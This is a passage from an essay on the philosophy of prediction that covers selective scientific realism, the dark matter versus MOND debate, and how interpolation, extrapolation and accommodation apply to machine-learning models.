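Many realists now defend only parts of a theory. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argued in the 1990s that a successful prediction supports only the parts that produced it, a position called selective realism. On this view, the bright spot supported Fresnel's mathematics of waves but not the ether he thought they travelled through. The discovery of Neptune supported Newton's law and the hypothesis of another planet, but not Le Verrier's figure for its distance.

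Lyons objects that Le Verrier and Adams did use the false orbits to calculate where to look. If a successful prediction justifies believing every assumption that led scientists to it, then it justifies believing the false ones too. He also cites Johannes Kepler, who believed that the Sun was divine and sent out rays that pushed the planets round. Kepler inferred that the Sun spins in the same direction as the planets orbit, and completes a turn faster than any planet completes an orbit. Observations of sunspots in 1611 and 1612 showed that the Sun does spin, but no such rays exist. Astronomers now think the Sun and planets move in the same direction because they formed from one rotating cloud. Kepler's prediction was also fairly easy to get right by luck, since a spinning Sun had to turn one way or the other.

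Lyons (2016), in *Epistemic selectivity, historical threats, and the non-epistemic tenets of scientific realism*, offers a more recent example. In 1917 Willem de Sitter described a static universe containing no matter, in which light from distant objects would look redder because atoms there vibrate more slowly. Edwin Hubble reported in 1929 that the redshift of galaxies increases with distance, and he suggested that this might be de Sitter's effect. Astronomers now attribute the redshift to the expansion of the universe. By 1932 de Sitter was describing his own model as a universe "with expansion but without matter". As with Sommerfeld, some of the mathematics remained useful after its original interpretation, in this case a static universe, was abandoned.

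Lyons argues that one false assumption that produced a new success refutes the claim that all such assumptions are approximately true. Park (2019) replies in *In Defense of Realism and Selectivism from Lyons’s Objections* that realism is a statistical claim about most successful theories. A few exceptions can't refute that version, but testing it would require a fair sample of successful theories, and both sides mostly argue from famous cases. Vickers adds that a very precise success is hard to dismiss as an exception, because realists usually take precision as the best sign of truth.

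### Finding the right part in time

Selective realism is of little use to working scientists if they can identify the right parts of a theory only after a better theory has replaced it. Psillos proposed a test that does not depend on hindsight. A hypothesis deserves credit for a prediction if the rest of the theory does not yield the prediction on its own, and if no other available hypothesis could take its place. Replacements made up just to fit the result do not count.

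Lyons complains that Psillos never applies this test to his own examples, and that the word "available" is too vague unless Psillos also says when. For example, nobody in 1916 had another way to derive the fine structure, so Sommerfeld's orbits would probably have passed the test. They would have failed it in 1928 because another derivation was available by then, although neither Sommerfeld's calculation nor the hydrogen spectrum had changed.

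Vickers prefers to give different parts of a theory different amounts of credit, with less going to an assumption that could be swapped for another without changing the prediction. Astronomers could have applied this to Neptune immediately. Adams and Le Verrier assumed different distances but gave directions only about three degrees apart, which suggested that finding the planet would be weak evidence about its distance. To apply it to Sommerfeld's orbits in 1916, physicists would have needed an alternative that nobody had yet thought of.

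Gauvain Leconte responds that a successful prediction entitles us to believe that some part of the theory is true, but not to say which part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view sceptical realism. It fits the historical cases better than confidence in whole theories does, but gives little help to anyone who wants to extrapolate. An astronomer who trusted all of Le Verrier's results would have found Neptune in 1846 but looked for it in the wrong part of the sky a century later.

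## The dispute over dark matter and modified gravity

Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit because of an unseen planet, while explaining Mercury's orbit took a new law of gravity. Astronomers have faced a similar choice about galaxies since the 1970s, because galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter can explain. Most physicists think unseen matter is responsible, while a minority want to change the laws of gravity or motion. Both sides have made successful predictions, but they disagree about which ones count as evidence.

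### Too little visible mass

In Newtonian physics, a gas cloud that circles outside most of a galaxy's mass M, at a distance r from the centre, moves at a speed of

V = √(GM/r)

Orbital speed should fall with distance from a galaxy's centre, as it does for the planets around the Sun. If a galaxy's visible matter has the mass of 50 billion Suns, Newton's law gives a speed of 118 kilometres per second at 50,000 light-years from the centre and 59 at 200,000. By about 1980, Vera Rubin, Albert Bosma and others had found that the speed usually levels off and stays nearly constant as far out as they could measure. If this galaxy rotates at 168 kilometres per second at both distances, Newton's law requires twice the visible mass within 50,000 light-years and eight times the visible mass within 200,000.

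Standard cosmology accounts for the difference with dark matter, which gives off no light and surrounds each galaxy in a large halo. According to *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (Duerr and Wolf, 2023), dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of all matter in this theory, and nobody knows what it consists of.

In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, in which Newton's rules fail at very low accelerations. Let g_N be the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter alone. Where g_N is large, the true acceleration g equals it. Where g_N is far below a constant a₀, the true acceleration is larger:

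g = √(g_N × a₀)

The constant is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, roughly 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. For a circular orbit g is V²/r, and far from the centre g_N is GM/r². Substituting both gives

V²/r = √(GMa₀) / r

The distance cancels, which makes the speed constant, and squaring both sides leaves

V⁴ = GMa₀

Fifty billion solar masses is 9.95 × 10⁴⁰ kilograms, so V⁴ is 7.97 × 10²⁰ m⁴/s⁴ and V is 168 kilometres per second. A flat disc rotates slightly faster than a sphere of the same mass, which raises V to about 178 kilometres per second.

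### What Milgrom knew in 1983

Milgrom designed the rule to make rotation speeds constant. He also knew from the Tully–Fisher relation, published in 1977, that brighter galaxies rotate faster. Astronomers had to use galaxy data to set a₀, so those data give MOND only conditional support.

It is harder to say whether Milgrom predicted the fourth power. Suppose the true acceleration at low values varied as some power p of g_N. The speed squared would then vary as r to the power 1 − 2p, which is constant only if p is one half, and that value also gives V⁴. So once Milgrom had decided that the change depends on acceleration and that speeds level off, he could not choose the power of V separately. Observers in 1983 put that power between 2.5 and 5. In *Predictions and Outcomes for the Dynamics of Rotating Galaxies* (2020), the astronomer Stacy McGaugh answers "yes and no" to whether Milgrom predicted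 it. The table follows his classification.

| Fact about galaxies | Known in 1983? | Status for MOND |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays constant far from the centre | Yes | Built in |
| How much mass goes with a given speed | Yes | Used to set a₀ |
| Mass varies as the fourth power of speed | Only roughly | Partly predicted |
| Gas counts as much as stars | No | Predicted |
| Diffuse galaxies follow the same relation | No | Predicted |

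The last row is MOND's best-known success. If two galaxies have equal mass, but the matter in one, including any dark matter, is spread over four times the radius, Newton's law makes the diffuse galaxy rotate at half the speed. In MOND, both level off at the same speed. Milgrom stated this in 1983. According to the review *Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND)* (2011), most astronomers then thought that nearly all disc galaxies were about equally bright for their size. In the 1990s, several groups measured faint, diffuse galaxies and found them on the same relation as the others.

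McGaugh was working with dark matter at the time. He recalls in *Missing the Point* (2011) that he expected diffuse galaxies to have thin halos and depart from the relation, and that the data soon proved him wrong. The test was fair because both forecasts were made before the measurements and they disagreed.

Dark matter can accommodate the result only if the halo compensates for the thinner visible matter. The simplest halo models also have mass varying as the cube of speed, rather than the observed fourth power. A galaxy with a thousandth of the mass of another would rotate at a tenth of its speed under the cube law, but at just over a sixth under the fourth-power law. According to McGaugh, models that include the effects of galaxy formation typically raise the power to about 3.4 at most, unless tuned to reach 4.

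### Sound waves in the early universe

Standard cosmology's best evidence comes from a much larger scale. For about its first 380,000 years, the universe was hot enough for light and ordinary matter to move together as one fluid. Gravity pulled the fluid into denser regions and the pressure of the light pushed it out again, creating sound waves. When atoms formed, the light escaped, and radio telescopes now detect it as the microwave background. The waves left slightly hotter and colder patches in this background, and a plot of the strength of these temperature variations against their apparent size has a series of peaks.

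Peebles and Jer Yu calculated such a pattern in 1970, as did Rashid Sunyaev and Yakov Zeldovich, about 30 years before telescopes clearly showed the first peak. Their calculations did not involve dark matter, so the existence of peaks supports a hot early universe but is little help in judging MOND. The heights of the peaks are more informative. The first peak comes from waves that had compressed once, the second from waves that had compressed and rebounded, and the third from waves that had compressed again. Dark matter adds gravity, but light exerts no pressure on it, so it strengthens the compressions and keeps the third peak high.

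In 1999 McGaugh calculated what the pattern of peaks in the cosmic microwave background would look like with no dark matter, as a stand-in for MOND, which had no theory of the early universe. He predicted that the first peak would be 2.4 times as high as the second, while standard models of the time usually gave a ratio below 2. The WMAP satellite measured about 2.3 in 2003. By then, cosmologists had accounted for the low second peak by raising their estimate of the density of ordinary matter. But McGaugh also predicted from the same model that the third peak would be lower than the second. Later measurements found the two almost equal, which refuted the model.

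Cosmologists fit six numbers to the microwave background. Two are the densities of ordinary and dark matter, one is the apparent size of the sound waves, two describe the ripples the universe began with, and the last accounts for light that electrons scattered later. The height of the third peak helps to set the density of dark matter, so, like MOND's value of a₀, it is not a prediction on its own. But the same six numbers must also fit several further peaks, and they determine how strongly the light should be polarised at each scale. Later measurements confirmed the expected polarisation.

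The sound waves should also have left a slight excess of matter at a fixed distance from each dense spot. The expansion of the universe has since stretched that distance to about 480 million light-years. In 2005 two teams, using the Sloan and 2dF galaxy surveys, found that pairs of galaxies are slightly more common at about that separation. Cosmologists had calculated the distance from the microwave background without using galaxy positions. The excess is also small, as it should be if only about a sixth of the matter took part in the waves. With ordinary matter and ordinary gravity alone, it would be much larger. This prediction was use-novel and temporally novel, and it extrapolated from when the universe was 380,000 years old to when it was more than nine billion years old.

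### Where each theory fails

MOND does worst in galaxy clusters, the largest objects that gravity holds together. It was meant to replace unseen matter, but it still requires some in clusters. In *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters*, Combes (2026) finds that MOND reduces the mass a cluster needs by a factor of 4 to 10, but the mass still missing equals about half the mass of the cluster's gas.

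In the Bullet Cluster, two galaxy clusters collided, and their gas slowed down while their galaxies passed through. The bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass stayed with the galaxies, although the gas outweighs their stars. To account for this, a MOND model in *On the residual missing mass of the Bullet Cluster* (2026) adds two clumps of unseen mass around the galaxies.

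*Revisiting the missing mass problem in MOND for nearby galaxy clusters* (2026) proposes that burnt-out stars could account for this mass. In 46 clusters, gas supplies 52 per cent of the mass that MOND requires, and adding stars and their remnants brings the total to at least 88 per cent. The estimate is based on a theory of star formation developed independently of MOND and on the heavy elements that dead stars left behind, so it is less contrived than choosing a mass to fill the gap. Dead stars would also have passed through the Bullet Cluster collision along with the galaxies, though the explanation requires a great many of them.

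MOND also has a problem at the much smaller scale of the Solar System. If MOND changes gravity, it should slightly disturb Saturn's orbit, but radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft found no such disturbance. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (Cookson, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that tested this form of MOND and put the conflict between the Saturn data and the galaxy rotation data at 8.7 standard errors. A version of MOND that changes inertia instead of gravity might avoid this conflict, but few physicists have worked on one.

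The plainest failure of standard cosmology is that nobody has detected a dark matter particle. McGaugh says that experiments have excluded essentially the whole range of properties physicists first expected it to have. Theorists have since proposed other particles, some of them much harder to detect. Combes adds that dark matter simulations predict more small satellite galaxies than observers see, and a sharp rise in density at the centres of galaxies, where observers find a flatter core. Modellers often attribute these mismatches to exploding stars, which can push gas out of a galaxy and stir up its dark matter. That explanation may be right, but it relies on processes that the simulations have to approximate with adjustable formulas.

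### Merritt, McGaugh and their critics

McGaugh regards a prediction made before the observation as the "gold standard", and finds that MOND has made many successful predictions of this kind about rotating galaxies. He argues that dark matter can often explain the same facts afterwards but can seldom predict them. The astrophysicist David Merritt makes a similar argument in philosophical terms, holding that MOND is the more progressive research programme in Lakatos's sense. The *Annotated bibliography* (2023) on the philosophy of astrophysics reports that he also considers dark matter and dark energy ad hoc additions meant to save standard cosmology from refutation.

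Duerr and Wolf concede that it is hardly an exaggeration to call MOND predictively superior on the scale of galaxies. But they argue that a new theory should also match the successes of the one it replaces, and that MOND does not do so for clusters or the universe as a whole. They also want a theory that is compatible with general relativity, which MOND in its original form is not. Jacob Bekenstein's relativistic version of 2004, called TeVeS, generally required gravitational waves and light to travel at different speeds. In 2017, gravitational waves and light from the same pair of merging neutron stars reached the Earth within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years, which ruled out TeVeS.

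A newer relativistic theory, by Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik, fits the microwave background, including the third peak. Skordis and Złośnik knew about the peaks and the 2017 result when they constructed the theory, so its agreement with them shows that a MOND-like theory can fit them but gives little reason to believe the theory. McGaugh, Schombert and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated Structure Formation*, call it perhaps the most successful attempt so far, but report an apparent conflict between the parameter values it needs at small, intermediate and large scales.

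Duerr and Wolf also judge MOND more ad hoc than dark matter because it fits poorly with the rest of physics. This is the weaker part of their case, since in 1860 the proposed planet Vulcan fitted accepted physics much better than a new law of gravity would have, yet Vulcan did not exist. Their point about breadth is stronger, because MOND fails when it is extrapolated to clusters and the early universe. But breadth does not explain why a rule with one constant predicted the rotation of diffuse galaxies, which anyone who prefers dark matter still has to explain.

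Merritt's criticism that dark matter was ad hoc is fair for its first use in galaxies, where astronomers inferred however much was needed to explain the rotation. But the criticism doesn't account for the scale in the galaxy surveys, which the theory could have predicted incorrectly.

### Bright galaxies in the first 500 million years

Astronomers date early galaxies by redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched their light. A redshift of 10 means that the wavelength is now 11 times as long as when the light was emitted, about 470 million years after the Big Bang.

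In standard cosmology, small clumps of dark matter form first and merge, so large galaxies take billions of years to assemble. In 1998 Robert Sanders calculated that MOND would make regions with the mass of a galaxy collapse much sooner, and wrote that objects of this mass would form by redshift 10. McGaugh and colleagues contrast this with a paper from the same year, based on standard cosmology, which said that present-day disc galaxies "were assembled recently". The comparison is a little unfair, since that paper was about today's discs, not the first bright galaxies.

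The James Webb Space Telescope began observing in 2022. *The progenitors of z≳10 JWST galaxies in the COLIBRE simulations* (2026) reports that astronomers have confirmed more than 30 galaxies beyond redshift 10. The most distant, MoM-z14, dates from 280 million years after the Big Bang, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *The James Webb Space Telescope has found the most distant galaxy ever* (2026).

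According to the review *Galaxy formation in the first billion years* (2026), most standard models published before the launch did fairly well up to a redshift of 9 or 10 but predicted too few galaxies beyond that, especially bright ones. However, *Bright star-forming galaxies naturally forming at z>10 in the Shark semi-analytic model* (2026) notes that the GALFORM model, from Durham, had predicted the numbers remarkably well up to a redshift of about 12.

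The models disagree because standard cosmology predicts the masses of dark matter halos, but telescopes detect starlight, and inferring one from the other requires auxiliary assumptions about how gas turns into stars. *How bursty star formation shapes spectral diversity at high redshifts* (2026) sorts most of the proposed fixes into two groups: early galaxies were brighter for their mass than expected, or their stars formed in bursts that briefly made small galaxies look like large ones.

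McGaugh and colleagues regard very efficient star formation as a rescue of the dark matter model, but a halo can turn at most all of its gas into stars. *Galaxies at z > 10* (2026) describes a survey of 36 massive galaxies at lower redshifts, between 5 and 9, in which only the three most extreme would have had to convert about half of their gas.

MOND's success here is also limited, because Sanders predicted when some galaxies would form but not how many. He also had to assume how the universe was expanding, since MOND has no complete cosmology. Many of the bright galaxies beyond redshift 10 contain between 100 million and a billion solar masses of stars, perhaps a hundredth of what a large galaxy has today, so they don't yet show that objects with the full mass of a large modern galaxy had collapsed by then. The observations favour Sanders's forecast over most standard ones of the time,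 but they don't refute the theory of dark matter.

### Pairs of stars far apart

Wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other thousands of times farther apart than the Earth is from the Sun, offer a cleaner test. Their accelerations are as low as those in the outskirts of galaxies, but a region that small contains too little dark matter to affect the orbit. Standard gravity therefore predicts Newtonian speeds. In MOND, the pull of the whole Milky Way weakens the effect, but Indranil Banik and Hongsheng Zhao calculated in 2018 that the stars should still orbit about 20 per cent faster than Newton's law predicts. For two Sun-like stars 20,000 Earth–Sun distances apart, Newton's law gives about 300 metres per second, and MOND predicts 50 or 60 more.

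The European satellite Gaia has measured the positions and motions of thousands of pairs of stars, and astronomers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same catalogue. Cookson and colleagues selected pairs with especially clean data and found no increase in speed at wide separations. In their cleanest sample, Newtonian gravity was up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. They argue that the gravity of an undetected third star can add to a pair's motion and imitate MOND's effect.

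In *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, Chae and Yoon (2026) reply that only 61 of those pairs were far enough apart to test MOND. They also object to one of the quality checks, which rejects pairs whose speed, as a multiple of the Newtonian value, is too uncertain. In simulated Newtonian data, they found that this check can remove more fast pairs than slow ones at wide separations, which would hide a real effect. Their own analysis favours MOND at more than five standard errors. It depends on how many pairs have a hidden third star, which they estimate from closer pairs, where both theories agree.

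A smaller number of pairs have precisely measured speeds along the line of sight as well as across it. Kyu-Hyun Chae's team analysed 36 of them and found gravity 1.60 times as strong as Newton's, which would raise speeds by about 26 per cent. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (Saad and Ting, 2026) reanalysed the same 36 and got 1.00, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. The main difference was that Saad and Ting let the size of each orbit vary freely, whereas Chae's team had calculated it from the observed separation. *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (Chae, Park and Yoon, October 2026) also let the size vary and got about 1.7. Chae, Park and Yoon attribute Saad and Ting's result to a coding error or to overstated measurement errors.

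*Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems* (Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues, 2026) examined 69 pairs of stars and found possible Newtonian orbits for 64. These fits alone prove little, because an orbit has six parameters and the relative position and velocity of two stars provide six numbers. Almost any pair slow enough to stay together will therefore fit, just as a six-coefficient polynomial fits six readings. The team also checked whether the orbits had the mix of shapes and orientations that theory predicts. The shapes agreed, and the team attributed the distortions in orientation to uncertain distances. Speeds were between 0.93 and 1.03 times the Newtonian value.

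But that range leaves out the five pairs with no Newtonian orbit. The stars in one of these pairs, HD 189739 and HD 189760, are moving too fast relative to each other for Newtonian gravity to keep them bound. Pasquini and colleagues regard the pair as a former binary that has probably broken up, while Chae and colleagues count it as evidence for stronger gravity. If astronomers exclude every pair that moves too fast for Newtonian gravity, the remaining pairs will tend to fit Newton's law. If they include pairs that are drifting apart, they will overestimate the strength of gravity. As with Dyson's blurred plates, the result depends partly on which data astronomers trust, and here both sides already know which choice supports their view.

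The case for Newton looks somewhat better, because several separate teams have found no effect and the positive results come mainly from two. In *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026), Saad and Ting also made new measurements of line-of-sight speeds. Their 57 usable pairs disagreed with MOND by 2.5 standard errors under one common version of its formula and by 1.5 under another, which is suggestive but far from decisive. None of the pairs had accelerations low enough for the choice of formula to stop mattering.

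*Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) proposes a way to limit such choices. It set out a method of analysis in August 2026, before anyone outside the Gaia project could see the next Gaia catalogue. That catalogue appeared on 2 December and, according to the Observatoire de Paris' *Gaia DR4* (2026), draws on 66 months of observations, nearly twice as many as the catalogue used to obtain the conflicting results.

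## Interpolation and extrapolation in machine learning

Tests of MOND depend on a single quantity, acceleration, so anyone can check whether the acceleration of a pair of stars lies outside the range measured in the Solar System. A model that recognises images takes thousands of numbers as input, which makes it much harder to tell whether a new image lies outside the range of the images it was trained on. Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolation" in at least three ways, so a model can be interpolating in one sense and extrapolating in another.

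### Three meanings of interpolation

In research on double descent, a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, as the six-coefficient polynomial fitted the spring readings. An exact fit shows very little about how the model will do on new cases. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on images with random labels. The networks fitted every label, although the labels had no pattern that could help with new images. When the same kind of network was trained on the correct labels, it also did well on new images.

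A geometrical meaning treats each example as a point, with one coordinate for each number that describes it. If there are two numbers, the examples are like pins in a board. Stretch a rubber band around all the pins and let it snap tight, and the area inside is their convex hull. A model interpolates when a new point falls inside the band and extrapolates when it falls outside. The same idea works in any number of dimensions. A point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the examples,

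x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

where no weight α is negative and the weights add up to 1. If a single number describes each example, the hull is just the range from the smallest to the largest.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds a category called hyperpolation, for predictions along directions where the data don't vary. Suppose someone has timed many pendulum swings, all on a 1.5-metre string, and wants the period on a 2-metre string. On a plot of release angle against length, the old swings all lie on one line, and no extension of that line reaches the new swing. The old timings alone don't show how length affects the period, although Newton's mechanics gives the answer. In other cases the data provide some evidence, as when a lamp throws a curved patch of light on a wall. The simplest shape with that cross-section is a cone, so one can guess from the patch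 where the light goes in the rest of the room.

The third meaning concerns where the cases come from. A new case is "in distribution" if it comes from the same process as the training data, as a random held-out sample does. Researchers call a change in that process distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. It also describes a model that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken in grassy fields, relied on the grass, and failed on a cow on a beach. If pathologists changed their definition of a tumour, a model trained on the old diagnoses would face a concept shift and start making mistakes on images identical to those it had seen.

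Whether a new point counts as extrapolation can depend on whether it is judged by the hull or by the source. If the training points are pins scattered around a circle, a rubber band stretched around them runs straight from each pin to the next. Any new pin on the circle falls outside the band, even though it comes from the same source as the others. A pin in the middle of the circle falls inside the band, although the training data contain nothing like it.

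*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) avoids the second problem by reserving "interpolation" for regions where the training data are dense. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of models used in quantum chemistry, instead counts a case as interpolation if the model turns out to be accurate on it. Under that definition, the common claim that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly is automatically true, so no experiment could test it.

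### The dispute over the convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued against the belief that networks succeed because they interpolate. They cite a 1988 theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large and there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d points, a new point almost certainly lies outside their convex hull. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. Even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, at 28 by 28 pixels, has 784 dimensions, and the standard collection has only tens of thousands of images.

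Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues checked three collections of real images. They also tested the idea that interpolation happens inside the network, which turns each image into 512 numbers before classifying it. The table shows how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images when they used only 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
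|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, almost no test image would be inside. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that working models are nearly always extrapolating, and that extrapolation in this sense therefore does not indicate that a model will perform badly.

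In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepted Balestriero and colleagues' geometry but not their conclusion. Images may lie along a curved surface with few dimensions, inside a space with many. Balestriero and colleagues had considered this, and showed that points on a curved line are as hard to enclose as points that fill the whole space. Bonnasse-Gahot responded by measuring positions along the surface. An image can then be between others in the same way that a village halfway along a winding road is between the towns at either end, even if it is far from the straight line that joins them.

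To find those positions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on digits and small photographs, then took the 128 numbers from each network's last hidden layer. A second network, called an autoencoder, compressed these into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and rebuilt an approximation of the original 128. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, preserved enough for the first network to classify images as accurately as before. In these small spaces, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

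With 16 numbers, however, only about half the test images were inside the hull, so the answer depends on how many numbers the researcher keeps. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since a model can interpolate along the curved surface while extrapolating in the space around it. That seems correct, but it means researchers have to choose the coordinates before they can say whether a case is inside the hull.

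Freeborn describes an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus that shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers but failed for odd ones. As a quantity, 7 lies between 6 and 8. But if the network receives numbers as binary digits, 6 is 0110, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000. Every even number then ends in 0, so no weighted average of them can end in 1. In those coordinates, returning odd numbers is a case of Ord's hyperpolation.

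Both sides in the dispute tested networks on images from the same collections as the training images, and disagreed about whether to call success on those test images interpolation or extrapolation. Neither result shows how a network would do on images from elsewhere. Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that an image's distance from the training data predicted mistakes better than whether it was inside the hull. Networks often misclassified images that were inside the hull but far from any training example, and were usually right about images just outside the hull but close to a training example. The pattern was less consistent for the weakest networks.

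### What each meaning can test

An exact fit tests only whether a model is flexible enough to match its training data. The convex hull of the training data is a sensible boundary between interpolation and extrapolation when there are a few measured quantities, such as the angle and length of a pendulum. When images are described by all their pixels, nearly every new image falls outside the hull, whether it comes from the same camera or from another continent, so the hull cannot identify the images on which a model is likely to fail.

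Changing the source is a better test because it can reveal that a model relied on something peculiar to the training data, like the grass behind the cows. But it requires knowing how the data were produced, and the shift can range from trivial to enormous. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that existing theory mostly covers small shifts. The paper proves guarantees that extend beyond the training region, but they rest on assumptions about the function being learned. Similarly, timing the pendulum at swings below 10 degrees puts no limit on the error at 90 degrees unless one also assumes something about how the period can vary with the size of the swing.

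### Held-out cases as accommodations

A correct answer for a held-out scan is use-novel, because nobody used that scan to build the model. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that such an answer is still an accommodation.

The following definitions of accommodation and prediction are adapted from Roger White. Suppose a model gives a correct output y for an input x. The output is an accommodation if the model "was selected to entail y for that x", and a prediction if it was not. "Selected" refers to training, which picks one of the vast number of parameter settings that a network's design allows, much as White pictured a theorist taking a theory off a library shelf.

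The argument then depends on what training selects a model to do. Pizzochero and Ratti hold that training selects for patterns and not for answers to individual inputs. They take their idea of a pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real when the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. For example, a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot, but a much shorter message will do if the picture shows five evenly spaced bars. A trained model is likewise a compact rule that replaces a long list of images and labels.

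A held-out image from the same source as the training images contains the same patterns. On this view, training therefore selected the model to get that image right, even though it never trained on it, and a correct answer is pure accommodation. An image from a different source shares only some of the patterns, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. A correct answer on an image that shared no patterns with the training data would be pure prediction, but the model would have reached it by luck. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that trained models never reliably make pure predictions.

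### Two Dutch hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti illustrate this with a network for detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They trained it on small patches of microscope images from a university hospital in Nijmegen, with pathologists' annotations as the correct answers. They held back two of the hospital's ten slides and also tested the network on 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its tissue differently.

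They measured performance by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. This is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher probability of cancer than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Over five training runs, AUC averaged 0.98 on held-out slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on slides from the second.

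Pizzochero and Ratti call this gap small and infer that the network had learned features of cancer that both hospitals' slides share. This is reasonable, since a network that relied only on the first hospital's stain should have done much worse at the second. But the gap looks larger as a count of mistakes, because the network put about 2 per cent of pairs in the wrong order at the first hospital and about 6 per cent at the second.

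### The prediction score

To place an output between accommodation and prediction, Pizzochero and Ratti measure how far its input lies from the training data inside the network. The network turns each patch into 512 numbers, which they rescale so that each patch becomes an arrow of length 1. They then define a prediction score,

S = D_k / √2

where D_k is the average distance from the tip of the new arrow to the tips of the k nearest training arrows. None of the 512 numbers is negative, so two arrows can be at most a right angle apart, which puts their tips √2 apart and makes the highest possible score 1. A score of 0 at k = 1 means that the network represents the new patch exactly as it represents one of the training patches.

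At k = 10, the median score for patches from the second hospital was 0.11 (an angle of about 9 degrees) when the network was right and 0.19 (about 15 degrees) when it was wrong. Nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21, and none above 0.36. The network was also less confident about distant patches, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between score and confidence (−1 would mean that confidence always falls as the score rises). Pizzochero and Ratti infer that correct outputs are mostly accommodation, and that the outputs most like predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

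Pizzochero and Ratti then tried a much larger model, Meta's ESM-2, which has 650 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from sequences collected up to 2021. They took 300 proteins added to a curated database in 2026 and hid 15 per cent of the amino acids in each. For the 5,583 amino acids that ESM-2 filled in correctly, the median score was 0.17 at k = 10 and 0.22 at k = 1,000. They compared the proteins with a sample of 10,000 older sequences instead of the full training set, which can only have made the scores too high.

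A protein that is new to a database may be closely related to an older one, as Pizzochero and Ratti acknowledge, so testing a model on newly added proteins does not necessarily test extrapolation. The score also averages over a whole protein, so it cannot show whether a particular hidden amino acid was easy to infer from similar sequences or whether the model had little basis for getting it right.

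### Whether the argument also applies to physics

If a success counts as an accommodation whenever the new case shares a pattern with old data, then successes in physics seem to count as accommodations too. A pendulum at 90 degrees obeys the same gravity as a pendulum at 5 degrees, and the gravity that moves the planets also bent the starlight that Eddington photographed. Pizzochero and Ratti raise this objection and reply that data are not the only guide to choosing a scientific theory. Einstein also relied on principles, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which determined part of what his theory implies about starlight. The constraints on a trained model are generic, so what it implies about a new case comes almost entirely from the patterns in its data.

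The reply works for general relativity and for the pendulum equation. But principles also depend on some data. Physicists believed in the equivalence principle partly because they had found that different bodies fall at the same rate. Some scientific successes also had little theory behind them. On this account, Mendeleev's prediction of gallium from its neighbours would be mostly accommodation. Some models also have more than generic constraints. The designers of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, built in geometrical rules that any real molecule must obey. The difference between theories and models is therefore a matter of degree.

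It also seems wrong to treat held-out cases like training cases. The patched pendulum rule was certain to match the period at 90 degrees, but a network that has fitted its training images might still fail on held-out ones. Zhang's randomly labelled images show that a network can fit its training images perfectly and have no prospect of success on held-out ones. A held-out test is therefore a severe test of whether a model has merely memorised its examples. But Pizzochero and Ratti are right about its limit, because if the network had relied on the first hospital's stain, it could have done just as well on that hospital's held-out slides.

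### Measuring distance inside the model

Patterns are hard to count, so the claim that most successes are mostly accommodation depends heavily on the prediction score. The score measures distance in the model's representation, which may treat two very different cases as the same. For example, the constant-period rule for pendulums ignores the release angle. In a representation without the angle, the distance between releases at 5 and 90 degrees is zero, but the rule works only for the 5-degree release.

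A low score can also be a sign of success. A network that has learned to ignore staining will place a cancerous patch from the second hospital close to cancerous patches from the first, even though they look different. Treating the short distance as evidence that the patch was never very new overlooks the fact that the network succeeded by removing this difference.

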